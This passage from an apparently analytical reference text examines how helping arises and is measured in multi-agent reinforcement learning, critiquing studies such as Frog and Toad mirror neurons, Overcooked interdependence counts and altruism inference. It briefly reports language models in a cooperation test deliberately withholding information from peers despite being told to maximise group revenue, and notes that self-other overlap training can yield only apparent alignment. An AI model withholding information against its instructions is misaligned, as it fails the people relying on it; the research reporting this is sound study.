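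The algorithms can learn to block a beam, as red and yellow did on the 2024 map. There they could practise on a single layout, whereas the 2026 test required them to recognise the need for help on maps they had never seen. Joint successes were also too rare to guide the choice of training settings, so Molinghen and colleagues chose the settings that got the most agents out individually, which favours lone escapes. They say they cannot tell from the experiment whether the cause was too little training, poor exploration or poor credit assignment.

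### A key that one agent has to give up

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task in which the agent that benefits cannot see the help, unlike the laser world, where every agent can see who is standing in the beam. Two agents in a grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1.0 once both doors are open. Whoever uses the key first must therefore drop it for the other to find. The task is called Manitokan, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

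Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so when it finds the key, it can't tell whether the other agent has used the key and put it down or has never touched it. This is why Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a "hidden gift". The agent that finds it has no way to learn that its success depended on what the other agent did.

Dropping the key after use takes the first agent one action, and it no longer needs the key, so this barely counts as help under a definition that requires the actor to give something up. Doing so can raise the first agent's total reward from 0.5 to 1.5 before discounting, if the other agent then opens its door. If incentives alone determined whether agents help, dropping the key should be easy to learn.

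All nine methods failed, including VDN, QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. After 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the world, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. In the 2025 preprint, the rate at which agents dropped the key fell to exactly zero with VDN, QMIX and two other methods. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors and then almost always kept the key.

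An agent that doesn't know whether its door is open may drop the key too soon, so Malenfant and Richards added signals for whether the door was open and whether the agent held the key. The agents still succeeded less often than agents acting at random. Malenfant and Richards then also told each agent which action it had just taken. Because the networks had a memory, an agent could now register that it had dropped the key some time before the collective reward arrived. The plain policy-gradient agents then did much better than chance, but the more elaborate methods tested still failed.

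It is unclear why the plain method succeeded where PPO failed. In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's limit on each policy update may need some correction when the reward depends on a partner that is also changing, but they leave the question open.

Even the successful agents were erratic, with large swings in how often they opened both doors. An ordinary policy-gradient update treats the partner as fixed, although the collective reward depends on what the partner has learned so far. Malenfant and Richards therefore add a correction term to the update:

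∇ⱼ∇ᵢJ_c · Ψ

Here J_c is the expected collective reward, and the two gradients measure how the effect of one agent's policy on that reward changes with the other's policy. Ψ is a scaling factor that depends on how likely the other agent was to take its action. A "self-correction" version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, so it doesn't need access to the partner's network.

Agents without the correction also reached a fairly high success rate when they trained for 26,000 episodes, so the term mainly made learning steadier. The self-correction version varied least. It was also steadier than two versions of LOLA, an earlier method that accounts for how the partner is learning and needs access to the partner's policy. But self-correction requires the designer to specify which part of the reward is collective. The experiments support the term better than the mathematics does,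 because the 2025 and 2026 versions define Ψ differently and derive the term from different assumptions.

### What a failure to help shows about incentives

Even a decline in helping is weak evidence that helping doesn't benefit the helper. In the key task, agents sometimes dropped the key by chance early in training. With several methods, they did so less and less until they stopped, although giving up the key could have tripled the giver's total reward.

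When a world is too large to compute the best policy, a researcher can instead make helping easier to learn without making it more worthwhile. They can add a bonus that preserves the best policy, script a partner that always makes good use of help, or give the agent a record of its own actions. If the agent then helps, helping was already worthwhile and the agent had failed to learn it. With a scripted partner, this holds only if an ordinary partner would eventually make good use of help too. If the agent still doesn't help, another obstacle to learning may remain.

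Another test is to start with a policy that already helps and continue training it on the agent's own reward. If the agent keeps helping while it still tries alternatives, helping probably brings it more reward than those alternatives do. If the helping fades, the result is ambiguous, because key-dropping also faded.

In Yoshida and Man's corridor, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether uncoupled Possessors failed to help because they had no reason to or because they could not learn that helping benefited them. Coupled Possessors learned to deliver food, so the sequence was not too hard to find. But coupling both gave them a reason to deliver and rewarded them on the very step when they passed the food. An uncoupled Possessor with a reason to keep the Partner alive might still have failed to connect the Partner's death with its own failure to deliver food hundreds of steps earlier.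 The case for blaming incentives therefore rests on the calculation that, once well fed, uncoupled Possessors had nothing to lose when the episode ended.

Wyrick avoided the search by training the Frog and Toad network on ready-made answers. Such a network can learn to help without finding a rescue by chance or waiting for its reward, so its success doesn't show that a reinforcement learner would discover helping in the same game.

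## What the Frog and Toad network learned

Wyrick trained the Frog and Toad network with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The network learned to copy the labels, or ready-made answers, that Wyrick's function gave for about six million game states. It never won or lost a point, and it learned to help because help was the labelled answer in certain states.

The labels are numbers: 0 for hop, 1 for jump, 2 for leap and 3 for help. Nothing in training connected a 3 with Frog's loss of energy or Toad's recovery. If Wyrick had called the fourth action "wave" and left the labels as they were, the same training run would have produced the same network, so it makes little sense to ask whether this network helps for Frog's sake or for Toad's. The labelling function was designed to raise Frog's score, so the help it prescribes is instrumental, but the network learned only to reproduce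 the labels, without the reasoning behind them.

Wyrick chose this method mainly for speed. A laptop could process millions of labelled states in batches, whereas a reinforcement learner would have had to play a great many games. The best action also depends only on the current state, so the network could treat each state separately. Wyrick did not test whether similar neurons would emerge under reinforcement learning, but thinks they could, because both methods adjust a network's weights in much the same way.

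### From a hundred numbers to one action

The network receives each state as 100 numbers:

| Inputs | What they describe |
|---|---|
| 32 for the ground | 1 for solid, 2 for rough |
| 32 for the players | 4 for Frog hopping, 5 for Toad hopping; for either player, 6 for jumping, 7 for leaping, 8 for helping and 9 for depleted; 0 for an empty space |
| 32 for the flies | 1 where there is a fly, 0 elsewhere |
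| 4 for statistics | energy, scores and positions, rescaled or set to zero for training |

Frog and Toad have different codes only while they hop. When either runs out of energy, its code becomes 9. The paper doesn't specify which statistics Wyrick set to zero, so the 9 may have been the network's only direct sign of depletion.

Each network has one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 neurons between its inputs and its four outputs, one for each action. A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 otherwise. Wyrick trained 50 configurations and saved more than 3,500 checkpoints, which are copies of a network at different stages of training. Each label gives the best action for Frog, so Frog is always the "self" and Toad the "other".

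The paper's main example has two hidden layers of 17 neurons each. On 100,000 test states it chose the labelled action 92.1 per cent of the time:

| Labelled action | Chose hop | Chose jump | Chose leap | Chose help | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop | 36,778 | 0 | 2,920 | 301 | 91.9% |
| Jump | 0 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Leap | 4,079 | 0 | 5,695 | 226 | 57.0% |
| Help | 369 | 0 | 3 | 9,628 | 96.3% |

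The rows must be the labels and the columns the network's predictions, because only the row totals match the shares of each label that Wyrick gives for the test set (40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent). The paper's caption has them the other way round.

The network was good at choosing when to help, but it hopped in 41 per cent of the states that called for a leap. This error could take Frog onto rough ground that a leap would have cleared. In a real game, such errors would cause some of the depletion that helping then has to repair. Wyrick tested the network on single states and reports no complete games, so the 96 per cent measures agreement with the labels and is only weak evidence of how often a pair of these players would get through a stall.

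### Measuring a mirror neuron

Mirror neurons, first identified in macaques in the early 1990s, are brain cells that become active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Wyrick looks for similar neurons in the network, ones that respond both when Frog is depleted and when Toad is. The study builds on a model by de Waal, the primatologist behind the capuchin experiments. In that model, perspective-taking and altruism develop from a simpler matching of another's state.

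Wyrick sorted the test states into four scenarios and averaged each neuron's activation in each. These are the figures for six neurons in the example's first hidden layer:

| Neuron | Nobody depleted | Frog depleted | Toad depleted | Both depleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.102 |
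| 9 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.036 |

Wyrick identifies neurons 3, 7, 12 and 13 as candidate mirror neurons. Neurons 9 and 11 respond mainly to Toad's depletion, and only while Frog is healthy.

A neuron's mirror score is the smaller of two increases in its activation, one when Frog is depleted and one when Toad is, each measured against the scenario in which neither is. A neuron that responds to only one player therefore can't score well. For neuron 3, the increase is 0.0483 − 0.0047 = 0.0436 for Frog and 0.0399 − 0.0047 = 0.0352 for Toad, so its score is 0.0352. (A second table in the paper gives a lower average for Frog's depletion, 0.042, but Toad's increase is still the smaller one.) Neuron 9's activation rises by 0.0539 for Toad but falls by 0.0075 for Frog, so its score is −0.0075.

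The *Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index* is the sum of these scores divided by the number of neurons. The example network had an index of 0.0054, and the highest listed for any checkpoint was 0.0123. Wyrick found consistent mirror patterns in checkpoints with an index above 0.005 and a validation loss (error on states held back from training) below 0.06, and little or no sign of them when the index was under 0.0005.

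The published totals show that the index also counts the four output neurons. One listed network has 22 hidden neurons, a total score of 0.31917 and an index of 0.01228. Dividing the total by the index gives 26, which is the 22 hidden neurons plus the four outputs. An output that rises when either player is depleted therefore raises the index, even though it reflects a choice of action and not a shared representation inside the network. The example network's total must be about 0.204. Its first-layer scores, including the negative ones, add up to only 0.036, so more than four-fifths of the total comes from the second layer and the outputs, for which the paper lists few activations.

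The index also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all of a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its constant term, then halving its outgoing weights, doubles the neuron's score without changing the network's behavior, so two networks that behave identically can have different indices. Dividing each neuron's increase by its typical activation would remove this problem.

### An early peak

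In the training run that Wyrick plots, the index rose sharply as soon as the loss dropped below about 0.06, then declined steadily while the network kept improving. Wyrick takes this to mean that shared representations are richest early on, when the network most needs flexibility.

The labels suggest a simpler explanation for the decline in the index. A player with no energy can't hop, leap or help, so whenever Frog is depleted the answer must be jump. When only Toad is depleted, the answer is often help. Early in training, the network can reduce its error by learning that a 9 for either player usually rules out an ordinary hop. To improve further, it has to distinguish Frog's 9 from Toad's, and neurons that respond alike to both become less useful. On this account, the index declines because the network is learning which player is depleted. Nobody has tested either explanation, but the decline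 doesn't fit well with the idea that mirror-like neurons make the network good at helping.

Wyrick also proposes that the network has to be the right size. One with too many neurons for its task can memorise the answer to each state, so it doesn't need neurons that serve several situations. The example checkpoints don't show this. The five with a high index have one or two hidden layers and losses between 0.054 and 0.059. Four of the five with a low index have three hidden layers, but their losses are between 0.077 and 0.081, and a network that had memorised the answers should have had a low loss. The low-index networks were worse at the task, perhaps because Wyrick saved them after only one to six passes through the data. A fair comparison would use networks of different sizes that have the same loss.

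### Three routes to an action

Wyrick then followed the positive weights from the first layer through the second to the outputs and described three pathways, each through a different neuron in the second layer.

Neuron 0 receives nearly all its positive input from the four mirror candidates, and its only strong positive connection is to the leap action. Wyrick calls this the self-preservation circuit because a leap takes Frog over rough ground. The neurons offered as the best evidence of empathy mainly promote an action that doesn't help Toad. Wyrick acknowledges this and suggests that the agent protects itself because the pathway doesn't separate its own distress from another's.

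One problem with this account is that neuron 0 is most active when both players are depleted, and a depleted Frog has no energy to leap. The neuron's influence also appears to be small. Its weight to leap is 9.62, and its weights to the other three actions average −3.84. Its average activation rises from 0.0007 when nobody is depleted to 0.0102 when both are. Multiplying this rise by the difference between the weights gives about 0.13, which raises the odds of a leap over a typical alternative by only 14 per cent. When only Toad is depleted, the same calculation gives an increase of 3 per cent. These are averages, and the effect could be larger in particular states.

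The pathway through neuron 7 of the second layer leads to help without passing through the mirror candidates. Wyrick calls this pathway tactical help. Neuron 7's only positive inputs come from neurons 9 and 11 of the first layer, which respond to Toad. But its average activation is 0.0089 when nobody is depleted and 0.0105 when Toad is, an increase of only 18 per cent. It falls by about half when Frog is depleted. The neuron may therefore do as much to stop help when Frog has no energy to give as to start help when Toad needs it.

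The third pathway runs through neuron 1, which also leads to help and receives both kinds of input. Wyrick regards it as a basis for affective empathy, on the ground that it handles Toad's depletion through the same channels as Frog's own. One can estimate how much each kind of input contributes by multiplying each connection's weight by the increase in the sending neuron's activation when Toad is depleted:

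| First-layer neuron | Type | Weight to neuron 1 | Increase for Toad | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mirror candidate | 0.0549 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 |
| 12 | mirror candidate | 0.0141 | 0.0153 | 0.0002 |
| 13 | mirror candidate | 0.0145 | 0.0165 | 0.0002 |
| 9 | responds to Toad | 0.0870 | 0.0539 | 0.0047 |
| 11 | responds to Toad | 0.0304 | 0.0656 | 0.0020 |

By this estimate, which is this reference's own, the neurons that respond mainly to Toad supply about three-quarters of the added input, even in the pathway that Wyrick links to empathy. Neuron 1 also hardly responds to Frog's own depletion; its average goes from 0.0028 to 0.0033 when Frog is depleted, compared with 0.0096 when Toad is. This makes sense if the neuron promotes helping, since a depleted Frog can't help, but it is odd if the neuron is supposed to treat Toad's distress as Frog's own.

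Weights and averages aren't enough to establish what any of these neurons does. Wyrick traced only the positive weights, although negative weights can matter just as much, and reports no test that switches a neuron off. Sanyal's hand-written controller stopped helping when he cut its coupling. A similar test here would switch off the four candidate mirror neurons and count how many of the 9,628 correct help choices remain correct.

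### A neuron that detects a nine

Even without the pathways, the mirror scores have a more ordinary explanation. The code 9 marks either player as depleted, so a neuron that responds to a 9 anywhere among the players will respond when either is depleted. It will look like a mirror neuron even if nothing in the network represents self or other.

A neuron could do this by adding up the players' codes. If every healthy player is hopping, the codes add up to 4 + 5 = 9 when nobody is depleted, 4 + 9 = 13 when Toad is, 9 + 5 = 14 when Frog is, and 18 when both are. The average activations of all four mirror candidates follow this order. Frog's depletion produces a higher sum than Toad's only because Toad's hopping code is one higher than Frog's.

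For neuron 3 the sizes match too. Take a neuron that adds the codes with equal weights, subtracts 10, and multiplies what is left by 0.0126:

| | Nobody depleted | Toad depleted | Frog depleted | Both depleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the codes | 9 | 13 | 14 | 18 |
| Output of the adding neuron | 0 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

This match doesn't prove that neuron 3 adds codes. The 10 and the 0.0126 were chosen to fit, and healthy players also jump, leap and help. Those actions raise the sums but don't change their order if both players act alike. Adding codes also doesn't explain neurons 12 and 13, which respond two to three times as strongly to Frog's depletion as to Toad's, so they must pick up something else about which player is in trouble. But the match shows that a neuron can score highly on the index without representing anything beyond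 the total of the codes.

A monkey's mirror neuron responds to two very different signals. The monkey's own movement involves commands to its muscles, while another monkey's movement reaches it through its eyes, so we need to explain how one cell comes to respond to both. In Frog and Toad, the programmer made the connection by writing both players' depletion as a 9.

Some artificial systems come closer to the biological case. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu (2025) compared a model that recognises actions with one that carries them out, and found that their internal representations became partly aligned without being trained to align. The degree of alignment was also somewhat related to success at the task. Because one model watches and the other acts, a resemblance between them is more informative than a neuron's response to the same number in two places.

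### Whether dependence matters

The game was built to test the idea that dependence between agents produces mirror-like neurons. Wyrick sums up the theory as

P ∝ f(S/M, E) · g(D, I).

P is the probability that mirror patterns emerge. S is the complexity of the input, M is the size of the network, and E is its error. D is the degree of dependence, and I is uncertainty about which player is the self. Wyrick calls this uncertainty the "veil of ignorance" after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The paper doesn't specify the functions f and g.

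The 50 configurations differ in learning rate, number of layers, neurons per layer and dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training). Wyrick reports no run in which Frog could advance without Toad, so we can't tell from the results what D contributes.

The training method makes this gap more serious. The network is trained on single states and their labels, never on a stall or its consequences, so the agents' dependence on each other can affect it only through which states occur and which labels they get. If a different game let Frog advance alone but produced the same states with the same labels, training would produce the same network.

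The veil of ignorance has a similar weakness. Wyrick locates the veil in the states where both players are depleted, because both then appear as a 9 and the network may be unable to tell which one is Frog. But jumping is correct in those states no matter which player is Frog, so the network doesn't need a shared idea of self and other to choose it.

Two controls would help to decide between empathy and a simple detector. Both are proposals of this reference, not of Wyrick.

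The first is to code Frog and Toad in separate blocks of 32 inputs, so that a depleted Frog and a depleted Toad never activate the same input. Changing Toad's 9 to a 10 wouldn't be enough, since a neuron that adds codes would still respond to both. The labels, states and network sizes would stay the same. If neurons still responded to either player's depletion, the network itself would have joined the two signals. If the index fell sharply, the shared code was probably responsible for most of its original value.

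The second is to remove the dependence while keeping Toad's condition relevant, which could be done by making Toad's depletion a warning. The window would follow Frog alone, and the labels would make leaping the correct action whenever Toad was stuck, because a stuck Toad marks bad ground ahead. Frog would then have to notice Toad's depletion without losing anything by it. Without the warning, a selfish Frog scrolling alone would never help, so the network could ignore Toad, and the mirror scores would drop whether or not the theory was right. If mirror-like neurons appeared as often as in the original game, they would need only a partner whose condition is informative. If they became much rarer, with separate codes in both versions, that would be the first real evidence for an effect of dependence. For the comparison to be fair, jump and help would have to be equally common in the two sets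 of labels.

Either control requires the labelling function, which the paper describes but doesn't print. Wyrick offers the data and code on reasonable request, and the paper's online listing names a public code repository. An undated copy of Wyrick's GitHub profile shows no public repositories, but the copy may be older than the paper.

Wyrick also mentions follow-up experiments that found similar patterns in transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and suggests that the approach might scale to them. The paper gives no model, data or reference for these experiments, so the claim of replication is unsupported.

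A replication in a language model would face the shared-code problem again, because the word "exhausted" is the same whether it describes the model or its user. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) raises a related concern about self-other overlap, a training method that makes a model's representations of itself and of others more alike. The method can produce behaviour that only appears aligned, and it depends on correctly identifying which activations stand for the self and which for the other. The shared 9 leaves that identification in doubt in the Frog and Toad network.

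## Measuring help and finding out why it was given

As the shared 9 shows, looking inside a network may reveal little about why an agent helps. Most studies measure behaviour instead, usually by the team's score. A high score implies that the agents kept each other going if neither can advance alone, but if one agent can do the whole job, it may mean only that one of them did.

### What a total leaves out

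If two agents collect 50 apples each, their total is the same as if one collected 100 and the other none. Wei and colleagues therefore also reported two indices that run from 0 to 1, one for how evenly the agents shared the reward and one for how evenly they shared the work. A work index of 0 in Cleanup means that a single agent cleaned the river for everybody, which the total would not show.

Neither index shows whether anyone gave something up for someone else. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemmas for learning agents, comes closer by using a separate count for each game. In one game, eating a blue mushroom earns the eater nothing but rewards the other agents, so the number eaten is a fair measure of help. But such a count needs an action with no selfish use, and most actions have one. A cook who puts an onion on a counter may be passing it to a partner or just getting rid of it.

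### Counting reliance in a kitchen

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that works for ordinary actions. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. Both cooks get the same reward for each soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither cook can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, one cook can do everything, but passing onions across the middle counter is more efficient.

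The measure represents a game as a set of simple facts, such as "onion 1 is on the counter". Each action requires certain facts and makes others true or false. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent when the later one requires a fact that the earlier one made true. The pair counts as a *constructive interdependence* if the object passed between them also ends up in a goal, here a delivered soup, and does not travel in a loop. This means the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

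In the following sequence, cooks A and B fill one pot and A serves the soup. The table leaves out trips to the onion dispenser, and the facts cover only where the onions are.

| Step | Action | Fact it requires | Fact it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A puts onion 1 on the counter | A holds onion 1 | onion 1 is on the counter |
| 2 | B picks up onion 1 | onion 1 is on the counter | B holds onion 1 |
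| 3 | B puts onion 1 in the pot | B holds onion 1 | onion 1 is in the pot |
| 4 | A puts onion 2 on the counter | A holds onion 2 | onion 2 is on the counter |
| 5 | B picks up onion 2 | onion 2 is on the counter | B holds onion 2 |
| 6 | B puts onion 2 back | B holds onion 2 | onion 2 is on the counter |
| 7 | A picks up onion 2 | onion 2 is on the counter | A holds onion 2 |
| 8 | A puts onion 2 in the pot | A holds onion 2 | onion 2 is in the pot |
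| 9 | A puts onion 3 in the pot | A holds onion 3 | onion 3 is in the pot |

Steps 1 and 2 form a constructive pair because onion 1 passes from A to B and ends up in the soup. Steps 4 and 5 form a pair, as do steps 6 and 7, but neither pair is constructive because onion 2 goes back to A. Only A handles onion 3. The team therefore has one constructive pair and two wasted ones. If A had carried all three onions to the pot, the score would have been the same, but the count of constructive pairs would have been 0.

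The count depends on which facts the researcher lists. If a pot already holding one onion were listed as a precondition for adding a second, two cooks who filled the same pot while ignoring each other would look interdependent. The measure also leaves out what the giver gave up. A may have left onion 1 on the counter because that was less work than walking to the pot. Constructive interdependence therefore measures how much agents rely on each other, and only some of that reliance is help.

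Biswas and colleagues tested four kinds of agent, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Each had trained with a varied population of partners so that it could work with strangers. The partners in the tests were a scripted cook, a copy of the agent itself, simulated humans and real ones. Of the 36 people recruited, five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. These are the averages with human partners, where an "opening" is an action by the human that the agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter:

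| Agent | Layout | Score | Constructive pairs | Openings the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
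| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Score correlated strongly with the number of constructive interdependencies in Forced Coordination (0.81), but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19). The clearest example of the weak correlation comes from agents playing with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit. The COLE pair and the HSP pair both scored 120, but the COLE pair had 10.2 constructive interdependencies, while the HSP pair had 1.8 and another 12.3 that were not constructive.

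The close match in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks. The best teams' scores are all multiples of 20, which suggests that a soup earns 20 points. If so, all four agents averaged almost exactly four constructive pairs per soup with human partners, as we would expect if three onions and a dish had to change hands each time. The count then adds very little information to the score. In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives 0.4 to 0.9 pairs per soup, so the count there measures something that the score doesn't.

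The scripted cook always put onions on the counter for its partner to collect. Over 50 runs, MEP ignored 76 per cent of its chances to collect one and COLE ignored 89 per cent, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored nothing. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive pairs, but would have averaged 4.4 if it had cooperated. Ignoring an onion can be sensible when a cook's hands are full, but that is an unconvincing explanation for HSP and FCP, which never delivered a soup.

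Some of the published figures may be unreliable. For MEP with the scripted cook, the table gives 0.83 constructive pairs but the text gives 1.83. In both layouts, MEP also has the same constructive counts with its own copy as with simulated humans, although its scores with these two partners differ, so one table may contain a copying error. The contrast between the layouts doesn't depend on these entries.

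Asking people about their partners is not a reliable way to measure help. After each round, participants rated statements about their partner from 1 to 5. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored most of the participants' attempts to work together, but participants still gave an average of 3.33, significantly above the neutral 3, to the statement that their partner had responded to those attempts.

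Biswas and colleagues also used the count in training, adding 0.3 times the number of constructive pairs to the reward. Over five million steps, the agents relied on each other more, but their scores stayed about the same. An agent trained this way has a reason to hand over onions it could carry faster itself, so researchers would need another measure to judge whether its cooperation was useful.

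### Unwilling or unable

Low counts of help are also ambiguous, because an agent may fail to help for reasons unrelated to its motives. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found a way to distinguish these failures from motivated ones in language models. Ten copies of the same model each hold some pieces of information and have tasks that require pieces held by others. Sending a piece takes nothing from the sender, so it isn't help in the sense used here. The instructions tell every copy to maximise the group's revenue.

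One of Yadav and colleagues' measures is the *response rate*, the percentage of requests that receive a truthful answer. It can exceed 100% because unrequested answers count too. To find the source of a poor result, they automated one side of the exchange. When a program makes all the requests, any shortfall must come from how the models answer, and when a program answers every request, it must come from how the models ask for information or submit their work.

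OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. It reached 95 per cent with answers automated but 15 per cent with requests automated. It could therefore do the work but did not share. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, reaching 86 per cent with requests automated and 26 per cent with answers automated.

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Without automation, it had a response rate of 95 per cent and completed half the possible tasks. With requests automated, it completed 17 per cent. Yadav and colleagues classify this as a failure to cooperate, and they found explicit decisions to withhold information in the written reasoning of weak-performing models. But the program that automates requests asks every holder for every missing piece in every round. This can make responding harder, so a model that normally answers its peers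 may fail to keep up.

### One rescue, several motives

Even a complete record of an agent's rescues may not show why it helped. This is an *identification problem*. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, more observations of that behaviour cannot decide between them. Environments that force agents to depend on each other have this problem built in, because they give a selfish agent a reason to do what a caring one would do anyway.

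By the stall inequality, a selfish agent helps when c is less than D·M, where M is the discounted number of further stalled steps to expect if nobody helps. Now suppose that the agent also gives weight w to its partner's reward, and that the partner loses 1 point per stalled step. Each such step then reduces what the agent pursues by D + w, so it helps when

c < (D + w) · M.

With γ = 0.95 and q = 0.1, M is 5.9. Under full dependence (D = 1), a selfish agent helps if it gives up less than 5.9 in reward by doing so. The limit is 8.8 for an agent with w = 0.5, and 2.9 for an agent with w = −0.5, which gains from its partner's losses. All three help when they must give up 2, so a rescue at D = 1 is weak evidence even against spite.

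The motives can lead to different behavior when D is smaller. At D = 0.2, the selfish agent's limit falls to 1.2, while the limit for w = 0.5 is 4.1. If an agent must give up 2 to help, only the agent with w = 0.5 still helps.

A researcher can also estimate w by varying how much an agent must give up to help. M may be unknown, because the agent may discount the future differently or misjudge its partner's chance of recovering, so the researcher needs to test two values of D. Suppose the agent gives up at most 8.8 to help at D = 1 and at most 4.1 at D = 0.2. The limit falls by 4.7 when D falls by 0.8, so M is 4.7 / 0.8, or about 5.9. At D = 1, D + w is therefore 8.8 / 5.9, or about 1.5, which makes w about 0.5. This calculation is this reference's own, and it assumes that changing D affects neither w nor the agent's beliefs.

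### Inferring how much an agent cares

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, address a harder version of the problem, in which the observer doesn't know what any agent wants for itself. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. They assume that each agent pursues its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. For two agents, λ is the coupling weight w. It is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one.

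The model also assumes that agents know one another's rewards and that each agent has the same λ whoever its partner is. It assumes that an agent's own reward depends only on the state of the world and its own action, and that the observer knows the rules of the game and the discount factor. The main theorem also requires the agents to be in a *quantal response equilibrium*, where each agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, given how the others behave.

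An observer who sees each agent in only one group can't recover the rewards, even knowing every λ, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, for instance when they differ only by potential-based shaping. But if each agent appears in two groups, and its partners' behaviour changes its situation differently enough in the two groups, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own rewards up to a constant.

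This is because a wrong λ goes unnoticed only if a second error cancels it. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that a selfish cook cares about a colleague. Within one pairing, a wrong guess about what either of them wants may cancel this mistake. When the cook works with somebody else, the two errors no longer cancel, and the observer predicts the wrong behaviour. Changing partners therefore serves the same purpose as changing D did in the stall. In the best case, three agents working in pairs are enough, since the three possible pairings show each agent with two different partners.

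The theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how often each agent takes each action and how consistently it prefers better ones. To work from limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis built statistical estimators and tested them on simulated agents. They scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1. In random three-player games, their best estimator had an error of 0.024 for λ with data from four groupings, and 0.352 with the same amount of play from one. A second estimator, which assumed the equilibrium behaviour that had generated the data, had an error of 0.059 with one grouping. One grouping can therefore be enough in practice if the observer has the right model of how agents choose. However, this second estimator did much worse in four-player games.

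Villin and Dimitrakakis then built a small simulated kitchen with three chefs, who worked in pairs and had λ values between −0.25 and 0. Observing all three pairings instead of one reduced the best estimator's error for λ from 0.076 to 0.008. They used the inferred rewards to build a new partner whose λ they could set. Raising λ made this partner more useful to the chef, almost as much as if they had built it with the chef's true rewards. When they instead inferred the rewards from a single pairing with an earlier method, raising λ did not benefit the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was working towards something the chef did not want.

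All the agents in these tests followed the assumed model, so the results are evidence that the method can find λ when an agent has one. An agent that only reacts to a code on the screen has no such weight, but the method would still return an estimate for it, which could be mistaken for evidence of concern.

### A test that separates four agents

The following test is this reference's own design. It uses the stall model and varies D, the partner's need, and how much the helper loses by helping. It also varies a visible cue independently of the need. The cue could be the 9 that marks a depleted player in Frog and Toad, which could be shown on a healthy partner or hidden on a depleted one. Agents can read the partner's true energy separately. Sanyal's lesion that supplied a wrong value for the partner's energy served a similar purpose.

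The partner must follow a script in which it never helps in return, because a selfish agent might otherwise help in order to get help back. The agents must also train on many values of D and c, and see both at the start of each episode. An agent trained only at D = 1 might keep helping at D = 0.2 because that is what it learned to do.

The table gives the predictions for an agent that always helps, an instrumental helper, an other-regarding helper with w = 0.5, and an agent that helps whenever it sees the cue. The numbers in brackets are the price limits, with γ = 0.95 and q = 0.1 except where a fly is overhead.

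| Partner's condition | D | Price | Always helps | Instrumental | Other-regarding | Reacts to cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted, cue shown | 1 | 2 | yes | yes (5.9) | yes (8.8) | yes |
| Depleted, cue shown | 0.2 | 2 | yes | no (1.2) | yes (4.1) | yes |
| Depleted, cue shown | 0 | 2 | yes | no (0) | yes (2.9) | yes |
| Depleted, cue shown | 0.2 | 5 | yes | no (1.2) | no (4.1) | yes |
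| Depleted, cue shown, fly overhead (q = 0.9) | 1 | 2 | yes | no (0.1) | no (0.2) | yes |
| Depleted, cue hidden | 1 | 2 | yes | yes (5.9) | yes (8.8) | no |
| Healthy, cue shown | 1 | 2 | yes | no | no | yes |

All four agents look the same in the first row, which is the ordinary situation in Frog and Toad at the edge of the window. The instrumental and other-regarding helpers differ only in the second and third rows. Of these, D = 0 is the safer test, because a selfish agent's limit there is 0 whatever it believes. At D = 0.2, a selfish agent that wrongly believed its partner could never recover would have a limit of 3.8, so it would give up the 2 needed to help.

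A loss of 5 to the helper separates the other-regarding agent from the one that always helps, but only if the weight w is moderate. An other-regarding agent with w above about 0.65 would also help at that loss. The row with the fly is a better test for such agents, since they would rescue the fly only if w were above 18. The first row also serves as a control, because an agent that fails to help even there may not know how, in which case its refusals in the other rows are not evidence about its motive.

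### What to record in each condition

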